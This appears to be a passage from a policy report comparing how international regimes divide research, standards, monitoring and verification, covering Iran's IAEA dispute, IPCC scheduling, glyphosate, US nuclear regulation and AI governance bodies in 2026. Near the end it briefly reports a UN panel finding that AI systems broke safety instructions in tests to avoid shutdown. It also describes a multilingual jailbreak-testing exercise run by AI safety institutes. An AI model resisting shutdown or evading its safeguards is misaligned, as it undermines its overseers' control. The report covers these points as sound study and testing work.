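Iran called the resolution political and announced that it would open a new enrichment site. It declared the site, in Isfahan, to the agency the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning. The United States later joined the attacks, which continued until 24 June. The agency stopped its inspections at once and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

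Iranian officials blamed the agency as well as the attackers. The National (2025) reported that Javad Zarif, a former foreign minister, accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of complicity in the deaths of Iranians because Israel had used Grossi's report as a pretext. A foreign ministry spokesman said the same of the board's resolution. Grossi called the idea that a report could be a green light for an attack "absolutely absurd". Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that the agency's reports reflect "technical facts, not political judgments".

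The attack came one day after the finding, but the timing alone does not show that the finding caused it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that he had ordered the operation the previous November and had first planned it for April. If so, Israel decided to attack well before the vote, and even before Grossi's report of 31 May. The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend in public. The agency has little control over how governments use its reports, and even an accurate report can serve as an excuse. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* judged that Iran either greatly overestimates the agency's mandate and powers or deliberately misrepresents them.

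Iran also complained that the agency did not condemn the strikes. Grossi had said on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and had recalled resolutions that call such attacks violations of international law, but he had not condemned Israel by name. Iran's other complaint was about secrecy. In May 2025 two inspectors mistakenly took pages describing the interior of the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The IAEA returned them, expressed regret and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, but Iran still barred the two inspectors. No public evidence shows that the attackers used the agency's information to choose targets, but a government that expects more bombing will worry about anyone who knows where its uranium is.

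The board's later decisions give some evidence of how its judgments affect access.

| Date | What the board did | How Iran responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | Removed 27 of the agency's cameras |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Announced a new enrichment site, one day before the strikes |
| November 2025 | Urged Iran to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium | Cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections |
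| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

Iran removed the cameras three years before the strikes, so war can't have been the reason. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo, and by the board's November meeting inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the bombing had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) explains that the board's new resolution prompted Iran to cancel the agreement that month. Iran treats access as something it can withdraw when it dislikes a judgment.

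The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency again stopped all its field work in Iran and did not resume it until around the start of June, with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station. After the attack, it is much harder to tell how much Iran was reacting to the board and how much to the bombing.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", that the agency had stopped work first, and that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend a duty it cannot perform. He also said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the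 NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards duties under any circumstances.

Najafi's point about danger is strong for the weeks of bombing. It is weaker for the autumn of 2025, when inspectors were working elsewhere in the country, and it does not explain why Iran has refused to send reports on its nuclear material to the agency. The remark about diversion does not address the board's finding. A state can break a safeguards agreement by failing to declare material and explain traces of it, even if nobody can prove where the material went.

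The need for access may also have delayed the board's response. Under the agency's statute, a finding of non-compliance should lead to a report to the Security Council. The board waited almost 15 months before voting to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The four Western governments said it had waited to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The delay was reasonable diplomacy, but it made a legal step depend partly on hopes of getting the inspectors back in.

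Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council has achieved little so far. The Council met on 27 October, but Russia and China can veto new sanctions, and the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal had already returned in 2025. Russia and China joined Iran in warning that the decision to report it could politicize a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president said the country was willing to accept verification, but only within a diplomatic agreement.

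Grossi's career is another possible source of bias. He was a candidate for UN Secretary-General in 2026, as Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026) noted. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a candidate. That gave him a reason to please Washington, but the same reason to please Moscow and Beijing, which opposed the board's resolutions. Nothing public suggests that his candidacy affected the reports, but it made them harder to defend.

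By November 2026 the agency knew much less about Iran than it had before the finding. That month, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening new attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

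The largest gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it for 17 months. The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning the unbroken record of seals, cameras and measurements showing that nobody has moved the material since the last check. If inspectors returned tomorrow, they would have to measure everything again. If they found only 400 kilograms, they might not be able to tell whether the rest was under rubble or in another building.

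IAEA inspectors were due to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025 but have still not seen it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

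## Dividing functions between separate bodies

The World Bank depended on governments for capital while it ranked them, so it had a reason to rank them favorably. One remedy is to have one body raise capital and another rank governments. Governments often divide functions this way, but the division may only be between two departments of the same organization, or it may be between organizations with different members and funding.

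### Degrees of separation

| Degree | What is separate | What the functions still share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff and reporting lines | Managers, staff and files | One head, one budget and one governing board | The IAEA's inspectors and its technical cooperation staff work in different departments |
| Separate bodies in one regime | The people who make the decisions | The governments that appoint or instruct them | The Montreal Protocol has a scientific panel and a committee that reviews possible breaches |
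| Independent organizations | Members, money and leadership | Only what they agree to exchange | The AGAGE network measures gases that the Montreal Protocol controls, but the treaty's members do not run it |

The argument for separation has four premises:

1. The people who run one function stand to gain or lose from the results of another.
2. They can influence those results, for example because they control the staff, money or data behind them.
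3. In a separate body, the people who produce the results would be out of reach of this influence.
4. The improvement is worth more than separation costs in money, delay, lost information and confusion.

The World Bank affair is good evidence that such interests exist and that managers can act on them. It is less clear whether a separate body would be free of their influence, and what disadvantages separation would have.

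Suppose the solvent treaty's secretariat judges 100 factories a year and also raises money from the ten governments. Pressure from its fundraisers leads to 12 wrong judgments. If the governments move the inspectors to a separate body, pressure causes only 4 wrong judgments, but the inspectors now get the sensor data late and make 5 new mistakes. The total falls from 12 to 9, so separation helps. But if the same governments control both bodies and put pressure on each, that pressure might still cause 9 wrong judgments. With the 5 new mistakes, the total would be 14, so separation would make the judgments less accurate.

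### Climate science and climate negotiations

The IPCC is legally separate from the UN climate convention, with its own secretariat, budget and rules. It dates from 1988, four years before the convention. Its reports must be relevant to policy but neutral about it, as Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A*, while governments bargain over targets and money under the convention. But almost all of the IPCC's roughly 195 member governments also belong to the convention, so the same governments control both bodies.

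The IPCC also writes a standard that matters in the negotiations, the guidelines for national emissions inventories. Most of the calculations are a simple multiplication:

emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity

Suppose a country has a million dairy cows and the guidelines put each cow's methane at 100 kilograms a year. The country reports 100,000 tonnes. If experts raise the figure to 120 kilograms, reported emissions go up by a fifth although the farmers have changed nothing. The rules on forests give governments more discretion, because they may count the carbon that trees absorb on managed land, and each government decides which land is managed.

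*Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* criticizes the IPCC for writing its inventory guidelines much as it did in 1996. Experts nominated by governments agree on a text among themselves, so the result depends heavily on their individual interpretations. Still, choosing a methane figure for cows takes the same expertise as assessing the science. The climate convention's members also decide separately whether to make the guidelines compulsory, which gives some protection against the experts' mistakes.

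Governments have a more direct influence on the part of each IPCC report that most people read, the summary for policymakers. Authors condense a report of more than 1,000 pages into a summary of about 30, and governments must approve it line by line. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the process. The organizers project the text onto a screen, delegates ask for changes, and the authors judge whether each change is consistent with the underlying chapters. When delegates can't agree, the governments most concerned meet the authors in a smaller group to look for wording everyone can accept. The session usually lasts about five days and ends with at least one all-night sitting. Governments must also accept the full report, but they do not go through it line by line (IPCC fact sheet, 2024).

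In the sessions on the three main reports of the last assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 percent of the recorded interventions. Scientists from rich countries dominate the drafting, and the United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments.

Objections do not always succeed. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* says that the people who wrote the underlying chapter had expected trouble and had made sure that each sentence in it was well supported. The passage stayed in, though it was the last part of the summary that governments approved. The next year's summary, on cutting emissions, had figures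 that grouped countries by income until governments removed them. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* says that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the 2023 summary.

Delegates can evidently delete or blur a finding more easily than they can insert a false one. This causes real distortion, but readers can still find the missing detail in the full chapters. In return, a government that has approved every line finds it awkward to dismiss the science later.

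### The dispute over the 2028 stocktake

Every five years, the members of the Paris Agreement review their collective progress in a "global stocktake". The first ended in 2023, and the second will end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. IPCC assessments take about seven years, so the two cycles do not stay aligned. The IPCC noticed the problem in 2017 and considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates in between, or writing special reports for each stocktake. The group that studied these options ended in deadlock, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

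The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Governments have agreed to publish its final synthesis in 2029, but they have not agreed on when to publish the three large reports that come first. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they narrowed the choice to four timetables but failed for the sixth time to agree on one.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
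|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even under the faster options, only the report on climate science would be ready in time, though all three would come out before the summit.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and give developing countries time to take part.

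Both camps can claim to be defending science. India told the October meeting that the IPCC's work goes beyond monitoring and evaluating particular climate agreements, and Saudi Arabia rejected a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". These are respectable arguments for keeping the two bodies separate. But a government that dislikes what may be in the reports about fossil fuels also has a reason to want them published after the summit.

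The concern about participation has some basis. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, 6 of the 19 respondents from developing countries and economies in transition (32 percent) said their governments had reviewed none of the drafts in two earlier assessments, compared with 12.5 percent of those from developed countries. However, the least developed countries and small island states want the faster schedule even though they have some of the fewest experts to spare, which suggests that a lack of time is not the only reason for the resistance.

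The dispute then spread to the budget because some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC would have had to stop much of its work at the end of the year. On 4 December 2026, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on a partial budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on those talks reports that more than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to take part.

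Governments postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting. By that estimate, at least one of the reports will probably come too late for the stocktake. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, called the IPCC's upbeat announcement of the budget deal "misleading" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

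Separating the bodies didn't stop the negotiations from affecting the IPCC, because the same governments belong to both and each body works by consensus. For the same reason, merging them would probably not have produced a timetable. A fully independent academy could publish whenever its authors were ready, but governments could ignore its reports more easily than ones they had approved.

### Glyphosate and cancer

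WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), has its own governing council and raises much of its own money. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint panel of WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans" exposed to it through their diet.

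The two groups had asked different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, while a risk is the chance of harm at people's actual level of exposure. IARC looks for hazards, and its categories show how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. In October 2015 it put processed meat in the same top category as tobacco smoking. Eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 percent, whereas smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 15 or more.

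IARC found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mostly from studies of farm workers, and sufficient evidence that it does in animals. The joint panel, which advises Codex on pesticide residues, considered how much glyphosate people eat. It could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, but it expected no such effect at the doses in food. It set the acceptable intake at up to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, or 60 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. If that person ate half a kilogram of food with 1 milligram of residue per kilogram, they would take in 0.5 milligrams, less than 1 percent of the daily limit.

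WHO (2016) described classifying a hazard as the first step in assessing a risk, and said that the joint panel had taken IARC's finding into account. On this view, both conclusions could be right. But the difference between hazard and risk doesn't explain the whole dispute. In *Glyphosate*, EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, concluded that the chemical was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard at all. EFSA had assessed glyphosate alone and used unpublished company studies, while IARC relied on public evidence and also considered the commercial mixtures that farmers spray.

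Later research has not settled the question. A 2018 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. A 2019 analysis combined that study with five others and found a 41 percent higher risk among the most exposed people.

Many readers probably missed these distinctions. The Guardian wrote that the joint panel's finding "flatly contradicts" that of the cancer agency, IARC, in a report quoted by SEJ's *Glyphosate Unlikely To Pose Risk To Humans, UN/WHO Study Says* (2016). The panel's finding appeared two days before a planned EU vote on whether to renew glyphosate's licence. Opponents of glyphosate had rallied around IARC's finding, and Monsanto promoted the panel's, according to Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate unlikely to pose cancer risk through diet WHO says* (2016). WHO had to publish a Q&A to explain how two groups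 under its name had reached different conclusions.

Headlines are weak evidence of what the public believed, but the confusion also had legal effects. California law requires warnings about chemicals that IARC has classified as causes of cancer, and in 2017 the state added glyphosate to its list. Federal courts blocked the warning as misleading because most regulators disagreed with IARC. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay about $10 billion to settle claims over Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller. Most of the plaintiffs had sprayed the product, so a finding about glyphosate in food could not have resolved their claims.

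Separation also did not protect either group from suspicion. Critics pointed out that the joint panel's chairman also held a post at a research institute that had taken money from Monsanto. An outside specialist who had advised IARC's group later worked for lawyers suing the company.

A combined panel could have explained in one report that glyphosate might cause cancer at high exposures but was unlikely to do so through food. But it might also have hidden a real disagreement behind cautious wording, and experts who have approved a residue limit may be reluctant to conclude later that the chemical is a hazard.

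WHO handled the sweetener aspartame differently in 2023. It kept IARC and the expert committee on food additives separate but linked their work better by publishing their findings together. IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", a weaker category than glyphosate's, while the committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They explained that a 70-kilogram person would have to consume more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed that limit, at 200 to 300 milligrams a can. News of IARC's decision had leaked two weeks earlier and caused some alarm, but readers of the official announcement got both findings at once.

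### What happened when the United States split its nuclear agency

In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1961 the commission tried the mildest form of separation by putting its regulatory staff under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. But the division that developed new reactors still controlled the money for safety research. It favoured work on a future design, the breeder reactor, while the regulators wanted to know whether emergency cooling would work in the plants companies were already building. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts said they had doubts about the cooling systems.

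Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived among the regulators at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited its staff and habits from the Atomic Energy Commission. A valve had stuck open in a similar way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulators had made sure that other operators learned from it. Information could still get lost between offices within the new agency.

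The legal separation has not permanently kept promotion out of regulation either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on licences for new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers.

This history does not show that the split failed, since a combined agency might have had a worse accident. It also offers little evidence about separating research, standards, monitoring and verification from one another, because Congress separated promotion from oversight but combined nearly all the oversight functions in one body. The new regulator writes safety rules, inspects plants and judges whether operators comply. Congress also gave the regulator a research office so that it would not depend on the developers for evidence.

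### Carrigan's study of regulators with several purposes

*Structured to Fail?* (2017), by the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan, compares agencies that combined regulation with other work, such as running services or collecting revenue, with agencies that did not. It uses the grades that the White House budget office gave hundreds of federal programmes for their management and results during the 2000s. The combined agencies performed worse on average.

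Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated rig safety. After the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, many people blamed this mixture of duties, and the government split the agency into three. Carrigan was less convinced, because the revenue staff had already worked largely apart from the offshore staff, which makes it hard to blame weak safety rules on the desire to collect money. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties had wanted more offshore drilling, and a separate safety agency would have answered to the same politicians.

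The statistics and the case study are compatible, because agencies with several purposes may do worse on average even if a particular disaster had another cause. But the average doesn't show that splitting those agencies would help. Politicians may combine functions when a problem is hard and its parts need close coordination, and agencies with hard problems would get worse grades however they were organized. The grades also reflect the budget office's opinion of each programme rather than a measurement of how many accidents the programme prevented.

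The results may not fully apply to international bodies. Carrigan compared regulation with other kinds of government work, so a regulator did not count as having several purposes just because it both wrote rules and inspected factories. An American agency also answers to one president, one legislature and one system of courts, any of which can make it share information. When two international organizations refuse to cooperate, no one can force them to unless their member governments agree. Separation could therefore do more harm internationally than it does in the United States. Its benefits could also be larger, because an international inspectorate has no court to protect it from a powerful member.

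### One central body or many connected ones

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other regimes to compare one central institution with many. They considered power and efficiency the main advantages of a central body. Their example of power is the WTO, because negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body is more efficient because governments do not have to fund several secretariats and send delegates to many separate meetings, which small countries can least afford.

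But the WTO example also shows a danger, because environmental negotiators gave up tools they might have needed. Cihon and colleagues give a better example of the harm division can do. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs even though HFCs warm the climate, and governments did not agree to phase HFCs down until 2016. A body responsible for both ozone and climate might have acted sooner. But governments reached the 2016 agreement under the specialized ozone treaty, which already had a fund and a working system for phasing out chemicals.

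One weakness of a central body is that it would tend to need large bargains, which are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. In talks that began in 1986, about 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent. The later talks also covered services, farming and intellectual property, so the tariff cuts alone don't account for the extra time.

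Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central institution can be brittle. Companies or governments that want to control the regime need to capture only one body, and if that body fails, the whole regime fails. A regime with many institutions would collapse only if all of them failed at once, provided that they can replace one another. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing. If any one of them can do the whole job, the chance that the regime fails is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But if one writes the standard, another collects the data and the third judges compliance, the regime needs all three. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single body that is as reliable as each of the three.

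Both designs have trouble securing participation. A central body may drive away the most important countries if its rules are strict, and may achieve little if they are weak. Negotiators limited the legal duties in the Paris Agreement partly so that an American president could join without a Senate vote. The United States has since left twice. Under several smaller agreements, a reluctant power could accept some rules and refuse others, but it would probably refuse the ones that restrained it most.

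The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, favors a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Klein and Patrick argue that this would suit AI because different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, each can choose the members it needs, and governments can start with informal agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty. They concede that it can leave gaps, duplicate work and make it harder to hold governments to account. It also allows forum shopping, in which a government goes to whichever institution will give it the answer it wants.

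Klein and Patrick propose that governments address gaps and duplication by agreeing on shared principles from the start. That would help, but principles don't give anyone the authority to settle a conflict between two institutions. Powerful governments also gain most from forum shopping, because they can afford to attend every meeting and can draw others to a new forum. Combining every function in one central body won't change the minds of leading countries that oppose strict rules either, and a weak central body may discourage anyone from building a better one. Cihon and colleagues think that being stuck with a badly designed central body could be worse than having many uncoordinated bodies.

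Whether to assign a function to more than one body can depend on the function. Two networks that measure the same gases can catch each other's mistakes, so the duplication is worth paying for. Duplicating decisions about compliance causes problems, because if two committees disagree about whether a factory broke a solvent cap, its owner will cite the one that ruled in the factory's favor.

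## How AI institutions divide and connect the functions in 2026

AI governance in late 2026 resembles the regime complex that Klein and Patrick recommended, in which many bodies overlap and none is in charge. The overlap is greatest in research, where two international panels assess much of the same science. Several bodies write voluntary standards. No international body has authority to judge whether a company has kept an AI safety commitment, although the European Union has some of that authority within its own market.

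| Body | Research | Standards | Monitoring | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yes: assesses published studies | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | No: governments discuss AI but adopt no rules | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes: assesses published studies | No | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes: runs joint tests of models | Limited: develops shared testing methods | Limited: members test some new models | No |
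| Joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | No | Yes: voluntary technical standards | No | No: private firms audit companies |
| OECD | Yes: studies AI policy | Yes: nonbinding principles | Limited: collects news of incidents and companies' reports about themselves | No |
| European Union, for its own market | Limited: commissions studies | Yes: the AI Act | Yes: receives reports of serious incidents | Yes: can test the most general models |

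The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, is too new to classify.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

One resolution created both of the UN's AI bodies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives research to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and political discussion to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither may deal with military AI. The design works in five steps:

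1. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
2. The Panel assesses existing research and writes one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may report that a safeguard often fails, for example, but may not tell governments to ban models that rely on it.
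3. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year.
4. Two diplomats who chair the Dialogue write a summary of the discussion.
5. In 2027 the Dialogue's chairs will also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024 on digital technology. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

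The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first findings on 1 July, as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety. Its main warning is that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which they need evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act by the time they have it. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes of ethics and company commitments, and found that they rarely measure their own effects. It also reported that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

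The Panel reports once a year, which makes it hard to keep up with AI. One study it cites found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become 3.3 to 8 times longer between annual reports. The thematic briefs can partly cover developments between reports, though they go through less scientific scrutiny than the main report.

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the report came out, which gave delegates little time to read it. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that governments were the only group to rank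 help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that mainly wants computers and training may see little benefit in a new inspectorate, unless someone offers both in one deal.

The chairs' September summary found growing agreement on AI's promise and on the gaps between rich and poor countries. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments will have a harder task there because they will have to agree on something, even if only a list of priorities.

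### Scientific credibility and political legitimacy

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they have no such control over the UN Panel's reports. This makes the Panel's reports faster to produce and harder to weaken, but it also gives governments less reason to feel bound by them.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes the dispute over this choice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the Panel should set its procedures. Oweke negotiated for one side,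 but the text of the resolution is as vague as he says.

Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The disclosure rules make such interests public but don't remove them. Excluding all company scientists would have limited the Panel's expertise, because much of the knowledge about the most advanced models is inside the companies.

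The United States objected to the Panel before it had published anything. According to the Inquirer, an American representative said that the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of members "nontransparent". The UN replied that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The fear of lost authority seems misplaced, since the Panel has no authority and cannot even make recommendations. The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss, because a review by UN bodies is not independent of the UN.

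The Panel's membership also bears little relation to where AI is built. It has two members from the United States, two from China and 36 from other countries. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Wide membership makes the Panel more legitimate in most countries, but the two governments whose cooperation matters most have very little influence over it.

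The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicize the evidence. But avoiding recommendations does not make a report neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" because it leaves out the people who design and train them. On this view, a government that adopts the definition may overlook the people it should hold responsible. The criticism of the definition is fair, but as Salvaggio acknowledges, the report also attributes one kind of harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

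### Two assessments with one chair

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain. Bengio also chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, published in February 2026. The report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), while the Panel also covers benefits and has a mandate from the whole General Assembly.

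The two assessments provide less of a check on each other than the two networks that measure CFC-11 do. They share a chair, and the Panel cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma, which is the Panel's headline finding. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize saw views of AI risk converging across international meetings, partly because of the two reports. That convergence may help diplomats, but it should not count as two separate confirmations.

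Bengio's position also shows that research is hard to separate from politics in a small field. LawZero, a safety organization that Bengio founded, supported the Paris Call, a political declaration of November 2026. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution does not forbid such links, but a government that dislikes the Panel's findings could cite this one to question them.

### One test with several uses

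Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

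The institutes' main tool is the model evaluation. To test whether a model could help a criminal break into a computer network, testers build a practice network, give the model the software a hacker would use, and record how far it gets. They repeat the test many times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They may also compare the results with those of human experts.

A single evaluation of an AI model can serve several functions. The result is research, since it shows what the model can do. If other institutes copy the tasks and scoring rules, the method starts to become a standard. Institutes that run the same test can also compare results and learn from one another's mistakes. This is complementarity in the formal sense, because a shared method makes each further test more useful.

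In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise to find out whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. Participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers in five categories: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, theft of intellectual property, and "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

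The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and tended to be weaker outside English. The tests also had problems. The AI grader and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, literal translations missed local meanings, and reviewers needed clearer instructions on what counted as harmful.

Disagreement between graders can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 percent of prompts in both English and Telugu. A grader that misses 10 percent of the harmful answers in English and 30 percent in Telugu would report rates of 18 percent and 14 percent, making the model look safer in Telugu.

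Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the testers had spread 6,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and five categories, they would have had 120 for each combination. If the true rate of safe answers were 90 percent, chance alone could easily move the measured rate by 5 percentage points in either direction. A gap of a few points between two languages in one category would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. An exercise of this size is good for finding weak spots and improving methods, but a regulator could not fairly punish a company over one of the smaller gaps.

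### Access and measurement

Both models in the language exercise had open weights, which anyone could download and run, so the institutes could test them without the developers' permission. The institutes do need permission to test closed models before release, and most of the strongest models are closed.

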